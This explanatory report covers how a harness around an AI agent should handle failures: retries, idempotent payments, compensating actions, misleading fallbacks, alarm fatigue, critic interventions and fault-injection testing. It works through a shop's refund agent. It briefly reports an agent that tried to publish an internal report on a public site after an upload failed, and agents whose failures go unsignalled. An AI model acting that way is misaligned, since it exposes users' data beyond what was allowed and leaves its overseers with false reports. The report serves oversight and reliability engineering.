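| Halt | Further steps would do more damage | The job stays half done |
| Retry | The cause was temporary, or the agent made a chance mistake | The agent repeats an action that already took effect |
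| Fall back to a weaker mode | A simpler method can do part of the job | Poorer service looks like normal service |
| Undo | An opposite action exists | The undo fails or leaves something behind |
| Hand over to a person | The person has information or authority that the agent lacks | The case waits, or an overloaded reviewer approves it unread |

### The right response depends on the cause

A coding agent may fail to fix a software issue because the issue is too hard for most models, because its own model is weak, or because that attempt went wrong. Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a retry helps only in the last case. If the model is weak, the agent should switch to a stronger one, and if the issue is too hard, it should stop or ask a person.

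A retry can succeed where an earlier run failed. When two older Llama models attempted 522 issues several times each, differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. But alarms are poor at identifying the runs that a retry would fix. Shi and Assunção built predictors that read the first part of a run and reached an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same issue reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for the issue and the model, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions. Such an alarm mostly marks hard issues and weak models, where a retry is less likely to succeed.

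Early restarts can still save money. Shi and Assunção's *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a system called FailFast–RestartSmart reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but that restarting raised its success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

If the cause is an outdated tool description, neither a retry nor a stronger model will help. Each new attempt would send the customer another 40 cents.

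### When halting does harm

A crash or a deliberate halt after the payment but before the ticket update can lead to a second refund. The ticket still lists $40 as owed by the shop, so an employee may pay the customer again the next morning. The harness should therefore finish recording the payment before it stops.

Often the harness can't determine whether the refund went through. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a timeout can mean the action failed, took effect or is still in progress. Looking up the refund doesn't always resolve this, because the first request may still go through a minute after the lookup finds nothing, and a retry would then pay the customer twice.

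The best protection is an operation that is safe to repeat, which engineers call *idempotent*. Setting a ticket's status to "refunded" is idempotent because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Paying a $40 refund is not, but a payment service can make it so by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier for the intended refund. The service doesn't pay again if it receives a second request with the same key. The harness should create and store the key before the first attempt, since a retry with a new key would count as a new refund. Keys can expire, so a retry a week later may pay the refund twice.

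Zhu, Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents could finish jobs safely after such ambiguous results. The same check blocked all the agents from taking any action that might break a rule, for example by creating a duplicate. In 58 pairs of runs with two models, agents that received the evidence and a planner's advice on the next step completed the job safely, with confirmation, 30 times, compared with 9 times for agents that received only the evidence. Blocking unsafe actions was therefore not enough to get the work done. However, the planner had a full list of the ways each service might behave, which few organizations could supply.

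### Undoing an action

A *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. If the ticket and the shop's accounts are in the same database, the harness can update both in one transaction. The harness can't include the payment, because the outside company doesn't take part in the shop's transactions.

The usual alternative is a *compensating action*, a later action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The agent then has to cancel both bookings, or the customer pays for a trip that can't go ahead.

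RAC extends the harness to record every tool call in a persistent log. After an error, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then asks a language model to find an alternative tool. If both fail, ordinary code runs the compensating action for each completed step, starting with the most recent because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Perera and colleagues use code here because a model may lose track of what it has to reverse.

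If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification, and it is dangerous for an agent that sends emails. A harness should instead treat the tool as having side effects and ask a person.

Compensation doesn't erase the original action. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and a customer who has read a message still knows what it said. The shop can correct the 40-cent refund by paying the missing $39.60, but after a mistaken $4,000 refund it can only ask for the money back.

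Many developers save an agent's conversation at intervals so that they can return to an earlier point after a failure. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, distinguish three situations:

- The agent only read data, and the cause of the problem was temporary. Restoring the conversation is enough.
- The agent only read data, but the cause is still there, such as a misleading document. The restored agent also needs a note about what went wrong, or it will probably make the same mistake.
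- The agent changed something outside the conversation. Restoring the conversation leaves that change in place.

If a refund agent is restored to a point before it made a payment, it could pay again. The harness should therefore keep a separate record of outside actions and add it to the restored conversation. Even a complete record isn't enough, because outside operations must also be idempotent or have an undo that is safe to repeat (*Agent libOS*, 2026). The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents.

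### Fallbacks that hide failures

Suppose the harness looks up the price of each order before a refund, and uses last night's copy of the prices if the database doesn't respond. The copy is usually right, so refunds continue during a short outage. But the agent receives the old price in the same format as a current one. If the connection stays broken for a month, the shop issues more and more wrong refunds, and nobody gets an error message because the fallback hides the failure. Wu's personal assistant had a similar problem when a fallback script delivered leftover headings as a weekly review.

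Agents can also improvise their own fallbacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A separate safety check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. Without the check, the user would have received a working link to a report that anyone could read.

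Any result that relies on a fallback should be labeled as such. If a shop's agent falls back on a saved copy of yesterday's price, the harness can attach the price's source and age to every later message and record, count how often the copy is used, and alert staff when the count exceeds a limit. It can also restrict what the agent may do with the copy, for example by letting it answer a question but not pay a refund.

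### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures but raises a false alarm on 10% of successful tasks. It catches 45 failures (0.90 × 50), misses five, and raises 95 false alarms (0.10 × 950), so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are real.

The share of real alarms depends heavily on how often the agent fails:

| Situation | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
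|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| More reliable agent | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| After a harmful shift | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Starting point, with false alarms on 1% of sound tasks | 50 | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |

A better agent makes the same detector less useful, because there are fewer failures to find and slightly more correctly completed tasks to flag by mistake. If conditions then change and failures become common, most alarms are real, but by then staff may have learned to dismiss them. The third row also assumes that the detector works as well as before, which is optimistic under distribution shift.

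Reducing false alarms usually increases trust more than catching the last few failures. If the initial detector caught all 50 failures, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 32% to 34%.

Exact checks can raise fewer false alarms than statistical monitors. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a statistical monitor, which learns what normal runs look like, with code that recalculates an agent's totals from the tool results. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 sound runs (17%), while the recalculation caught 60% with no false alarms. In a later test on new tasks, the checks again raised no false alarms on 64 sound runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, or some 43 false alarms per 950 sound tasks.

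### What people do with frequent alarms

Hospitals have much more experience with alarms than operators of AI agents do. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson et al., 2025) reports 396,011 monitor alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Most were technical alarms, triggered by problems such as a loose electrode. Staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them. The median delay grew by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour for less severe patient alarms, and for every 128 for the most severe. One nurse compared the situation to "the boy who cried wolf", although the study could not measure how many alarms were false.

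*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians who received reminders from medical-record software. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests that volume and repetition reduce acceptance more than familiarity does, though a study of existing records can't establish the cause.

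People can react by removing the alarm. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar behavior among users of agents. In 80 of the 290 reports it analyzed of agents mishandling files, users had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

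Anthropic tested how well people review such prompts by having 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent, Claude Code, and replacing one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful in real work.

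In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. People seem to look more closely at an occasional question about the whole job than at each of many small questions.

Careful reviewers can also miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested and looked through an agent's work but skipped the check that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An employee who is told only "please check this refund" could easily make the same mistake. The harness should show the employee that the payment was recorded as $0.40 but the order was for $40.00, list what the agent has already done, and explain what will happen if nobody responds by the deadline.

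### When intervening makes results worse

Correcting the agent automatically saves reviewers work, but false alarms still do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict after each step whether a run would fail. When the predicted risk of failure was high, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

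The critic had an excellent AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. Yet when the harness undid flagged actions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on questions that require several facts fell from 64% to 38%. The same treatment hardly affected GLM-4.7 and lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate by two to four percentage points.

A critic that catches most failures can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 tasks would fail without intervention. The critic flags 180 of them, and intervention repairs 54. Intervention also interrupts 120 of the 800 tasks that would have succeeded, and causes 60 of those to fail. The agent now completes 794 tasks instead of 800, although the critic caught 90% of the failures.

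Vasudev and colleagues express the tradeoff with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention repairs, and *d* the share of sound runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In the example, *r* is 54/200 = 0.27 and *d* is 60/800 = 0.075, so intervention helps only if more than 21.7% of tasks would otherwise fail. The actual rate is 20%. AUROC measures how well the critic ranks runs, and says nothing about how the agent reacts to an interruption.

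In the experiment, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give the right answer. After a single rollback, the agent often dropped that answer and started an unnecessary search. This triggered more interventions, up to the limit of three per run, and the agent frequently failed to recover even with many steps left. Intervening would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points even if failures had been predicted perfectly. Letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but this works only for tasks in which a run produces an answer and has no outside effects.

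Intervention helped on simulated household tasks, where agents failed most of the time, but the gain was at most 2.8 points in the main comparison. Vasudev and colleagues recommend first estimating all three rates by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention. This is sensible, but the trial is too small for a reliable agent. If 5% of tasks fail, 50 tasks contain only two or three failures from which to estimate *r*. If intervention repairs 30% of failures, it must spoil fewer than 1.6% of the runs that would otherwise succeed to produce a net gain.

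### Repairs that worked

Dubey got a much better result by intervening only after an exact check failed. The agents had to gather facts with tools and report a total. When a check failed, the harness returned the run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue.

Some runs succeed on a second attempt by luck, so Dubey compared several kinds of repair with a plain rerun from the same point:

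| What the agent received | Share of 55 wrong runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rerun | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The failed check and the values involved | 36% |

Naming the failed check raised success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. Also giving the values did not raise success further, even though they often included the correct total. Only the advantage of naming the check remained statistically significant after correction for testing several methods, so the order of the other rows is uncertain.

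The checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, so none became wrong. In Vasudev and colleagues' formula, *d* was zero, so any repair was a gain. The absence of false alarms explains much of the contrast between the two studies, though they also differ in their tasks and models.

Dubey's method depends on having something exact to check, and the agents ran mostly on small models. The method also can't repair a faulty tool. When a tool kept failing or returned the same broken result, retrying didn't help, and the useful response was to end the run quickly, as a circuit breaker cuts off further calls.

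### Stakes, reversibility and the case against stopping often

A harness can treat some alarms differently from others. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) bases the amount of monitoring on how much harm a failure could do, whether someone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has by design, such as the freedom to choose its own tools. It lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. It also warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the agent's operators.

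One argument against frequent stops is their cost. Suppose each stop costs the shop $5 in staff time and delay, and 32% of alarms are real, as in the earlier calculation. If a small underpayment costs $10 to correct later, letting a flagged refund go ahead costs $3.20 on average (0.32 × $10), so stopping costs more. If the agent may be about to refund $4,000 instead of $40, the expected loss is about $1,267 (0.32 × $3,960), and the harness should hold the payment. Small refunds that go ahead despite an alarm should still be added to a list that staff review each day, so that errors don't go unnoticed.

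Frequent stops also leave human reviewers with less attention for serious cases. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that agents should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight.

Stopping too rarely also wastes time, because an early mistake can spoil all the later work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Placing confirmation requests according to a model of the time needed to check and redo work made tasks take 13.54% less time than a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. For the refund agent, the natural place to ask is just before an unusually large payment, while a mistake is still free to correct.

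## How can one show that an agent's failures are loud often enough?

A shop whose agent issues refunds can hold a doubtful one or call in an employee only if something raises an alarm. The shop treats every other refund as correct, so it needs to know how often the agent fails without an alarm.

### The assumption behind the design

Designers of fault-tolerant systems face a similar question whenever they assume a component will fail in a particular way. In 1992, the computer scientist David Powell defined assumption coverage as the chance that a failing component fails in the assumed way, according to Freiling and Armknecht's *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*. If an agent fails 100 times and warns someone in 90 of those cases, the assumption that it fails loudly has an estimated coverage of 90%.

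Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, warns that coverage sets an upper limit on how dependable a design can be. Apart from cases where the system works by luck,

P(system works) = P(system works if the assumption holds) × P(assumption holds).

In one of Powell's examples, each computer fails on average once in five years and must work for a ten-hour mission. To tolerate *k* failures, a design needs *k* + 1 computers if they only crash and 3*k* + 1 if they can fail in any way. The table gives the approximate number of failed missions per million, calculated from this model.

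| Design | 99% of failures are crashes | 99.99% are crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Two computers, assuming crashes | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| Three computers, assuming crashes | 6.8 | 0.07 |
| Four computers, allowing any failure | 0.31 | 0.31 |

At 99% coverage, adding a third computer to the crash-only design makes it less dependable. A single failure that isn't a crash defeats that design, and a third computer makes such a failure more likely. At 99.99%, both crash-only designs are more dependable than the four-computer design, which has more parts that can break. A more cautious assumption has higher coverage but doesn't always produce a more dependable system, so the designer needs an estimate of the coverage to choose well.

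A harness that pays every refund unless the agent reports a problem also relies on the agent to report its failures. It does nothing about the failures that the agent doesn't report, however well it handles the others.

### Accuracy and silence

Suppose agent A fails on 5% of tasks and signals 90% of its failures, while agent B fails on 3% and signals 70%.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
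|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 30 |
| Signaled failures | 45 | 21 |
| Silent failures | 5 | 9 |

B is more accurate than A, but it fails silently on 0.9% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for A. Per 1,000 tasks, A has 24 more signaled failures and four fewer silent ones. If both raise the same number of false alarms, A is the better choice when a silent failure is more than six times as bad as a signaled one. This is likely for payments, but less likely for suggestions that a customer will check anyway.

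The shop has to measure four quantities to make this comparison:

- *The failure rate*, from the state of the payment records.
- *The share of failures signaled*, not counting warnings that nobody received.
- *The false-alarm rate*, since an agent that raises an alarm on every task signals 100% of its failures.
- *The time until someone acts*, counted from the failure, so that slow detection and slow staff both add to it.

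The last of these can matter as much as the others. If the payment service switches to cents and the shop makes 50 refunds a day, only a few customers get the wrong amount when staff stop the agent within an hour, but about 125 do when the warning waits in an inbox from Friday evening until Monday morning. An average response time would hide such a delay, so the shop should also look at its slowest responses.

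### What a test without silent failures proves

Evidence from real failures accumulates slowly. At a failure rate of 5%, the shop would need about 6,000 tasks to observe 300 failures. It would have to check about 6,800 tasks for each agent to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically reliable difference in silent failures between A and B. Fault injection is faster because the tester causes the faults.

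If a share *s* of faults lead to silent failures, the chance of seeing none when the shop injects *n* faults is (1 − *s*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *s* is about 3/*n*, so a test with no silent failures rules out any higher share with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of faults lead to silent failures therefore takes about 300 faults (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one fault in the test does lead to a silent failure, the shop needs about 473 faults in total to show 1%.

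The faults must be independent. If a tester injects ten different faults 30 times each and the agent responds to a given fault the same way every time, the 300 runs provide only ten separate pieces of evidence, and the bound is about 26%.

The result is also a share of faults, while the shop cares about the share of tasks that fail silently. If faults of the tested kinds affect 2% of tasks, and at most 1% of those tasks end in silent failure, then these faults cause silent failures in at most 0.02% of all tasks. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) presents a method for combining the results of injection experiments with how often faults occur.

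The share of faults an agent signals also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose it signals 99% of timeouts but only 50% of wrong values. If 90% of real faults are timeouts and the rest are wrong values, it signals about 94% overall, but if only half are timeouts, it signals about 75%. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998) studies estimates from *stratified* samples, in which the tester divides the possible faults into groups and samples each one. With separate results for each group, the shop can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

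### Fault injection as a routine test

Some benchmarks already inject faults in a standard way. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) adapts *chaos engineering*, the practice of deliberately causing failures in running systems. The benchmark varies how often the agent repeats a task, how much the wording of the request changes, and how often tool calls fail. The faults include timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats and outdated data. Code checks the final state of the environment.

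Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Rewording clearly lowered Gemini's success rate, from 96.9% to 88.1%. In a separate comparison of faults, agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Each of these figures comes from about 80 episodes, so the best and worst differ by only four. Gupta notes that measuring rare failures precisely may take more than 10,000 episodes.

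ReliabilityBench doesn't measure how often agents fail loudly, because its success rate counts a failure the agent admits the same as one it reports as a success. Its count of "faults encountered" includes only explicit errors, so the recovery rates based on it leave out responses that the benchmark silently altered.

A tester can add the missing information with a few more steps. For the refund agent, a test could work as follows:

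1. Run the task in a copy of the shop's systems without a fault, and record any alarm as a false one.
2. Run it again with one change, such as a simulated payment service that reads amounts as cents while the tool description still specifies dollars.
3. Confirm that the fault took effect, because a fault that changes nothing can't test a detector.
4. Compare the final records with the correct result.
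5. Check whether a warning reached the staff, and how long they took to act.

Steps 4 and 5 together show whether the run ended in correct service, a signaled failure, a silent failure or a false alarm.

### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement of agents' reliability. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and from the airline part of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and further runs changed the wording, the data formats or the reliability of the tools.

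Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions, which differ in how much they reveal about loudness.

| Dimension | Metrics | Bearing on loudness |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Little. An agent that underpays every customer has a perfectly consistent outcome. |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests | None directly. An honest stop and an invented answer both count as failures. |
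| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | The most direct, if the harness turns low confidence into a warning. |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this could do | Partial. One rule for GAIA forbids stating false information as fact. |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Part of the reason may be that the overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics.

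The high scores for robustness to tool faults and changed formats are weak evidence about silent failures. The test software injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. According to the published code, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) return a fault to the agent, and 90% of those faults are explicit errors such as timeouts. The agent therefore receives an incomplete, malformed or empty result in only about one call in 500. The format changes are also visible to the agent. When the test renames a tool's parameter, for instance, the agent gets the new definition, unlike an agent whose payment service changes its unit without notice.

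Robustness to reworded requests varied much more. Most of the leading models handled casual rewording well on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different search.

Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by asking each agent after a task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. *Discrimination*, which is how well this confidence separates successful runs from failed ones (measured by AUROC), has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated or fallen in some of the newest models.

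Discrimination matters more than calibration for loud failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which tasks to check. On τ-bench, discarding the least confident answers made most models no more accurate than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Discrimination on that benchmark has improved, but not yet enough to give most models a useful warning signal. This evidence comes from just 26 tasks, however.

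The researchers used only 26 tasks because earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' measured calibration. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and confidently reports success looks like a silent failure, so a tester should check some apparent silent failures by hand.

None of the twelve metrics measures how many failures came with a warning. Testers could calculate this from similar runs if they also labeled each final message and recorded every alarm.

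### Breaking things to test the detectors

Detectors can fail silently as well. A program that compares payments with orders raises no alarm when everything is correct or when someone forgot to switch it on. Ordinary tests of the agent rarely reveal the difference, because a good agent makes few errors for the detector to catch. Wu's checks that passed for months without testing anything were discovered only after a deliberate violation.

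The shop should therefore cause every condition that a detector is meant to catch. For example, it can record a 40-cent payment for a $40 test order and see whether an employee receives the alert. It should also cut off the data the detector needs. If the order database is unreachable, the program should report that it could not check the payment. If it instead treats missing data as "no mismatch found", payments will go unchecked during the outage without anyone being alerted.

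The employees who receive alerts need testing too, since their response time is one of the four quantities. They will probably react faster if they know a test is under way, so some tests should be unannounced. Anthropic measured people's attention this way in an experiment that planted dangerous commands among ordinary approval prompts.

After a change, the shop has to repeat the relevant tests. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay essentially the same, so anyone who introduces a new model, prompt, policy or tool has to retest the parts it affects. They also count a justified abstention or handover as reliable behavior, as Wang and colleagues do with safe termination.

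### Faults that nobody thought to inject

Injected faults sample only the changes the tester thought of. If 300 faults drawn from a list all end loudly, the 1% bound applies only to faults drawn in the same way from that list. If the list includes timeouts, missing tools and malformed data but no change of unit, the result gives no assurance about unit changes, however many faults the tester injects.

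Suppose 80% of the faults the agent will meet resemble those on the list, and at least 99% of these end loudly. By Powell's formula, the test then guarantees a loud ending for only 79.2% of all faults (0.80 × 0.99). The true share may be much higher, because detectors often catch faults they weren't designed for, but the test doesn't show whether it is. The guarantee also depends on the 80% figure, which nobody knows in advance.

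Testers can reduce the problem by taking faults from incident records and the change logs of outside services, and by having someone who didn't build the detectors choose them. They can also hold out one group of faults while developing the detectors, then test the detectors on that group. SilentGuard did much worse in a similar test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variations, such as by renaming fields or changing response formats. They also recommend repeating the tests regularly as the world changes. A generator still produces only the kinds of change that its designers built into it.

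### What monitoring after release can add

Real use includes changes that no tester imagined. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (AI 800-4), gives three reasons to keep measuring a system after release: to confirm that it works as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to reveal unexpected consequences of using it in a new setting. The findings can improve the tests before the next release. In the shop's case, each silent failure that someone discovers is added to the faults injected during testing.

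The report draws on three workshops and 87 publications. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A silent refund error falls mainly under functionality, which covers whether the system still works as intended. A broken alert falls under operations, and an alert that staff ignore falls under human factors.

Rao and colleagues document what practitioners find difficult but don't test any monitoring methods. After release, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs may also be scattered across several systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. Automatic requests for feedback are a poor substitute for correct answers, since one workshop participant expected people to ignore them or to answer only when unhappy.

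A random audit avoids some of these problems. Suppose the shop makes 1,500 refunds in a month. The agent or its harness raises 100 alarms, and 60 turn out to be real failures. Staff then check a random 300 of the 1,400 refunds without an alarm and find two mistakes. This suggests about nine silent failures among the 1,400, so the system signaled roughly 87% of its failures (60 out of 69). With only two mistakes in the sample, the 95% range is wide, from about 64% to 98%.

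Unlike an injection test, this estimate includes faults that nobody anticipated. But it describes only the past month, and it can miss mistakes that the staff don't recognize. The shop also needs the total number of refunds, because three complaints in 300 refunds is a much higher rate than three in 30,000. Pan and colleagues point out that incident counts aren't rates unless someone also records how much work the system did.

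Someone also has to act on what monitoring finds. At one workshop, a participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list responsibility for fixing incidents as an open question. Before release, the shop can settle it for its own agent by naming an employee on each shift who has the authority to stop refunds.
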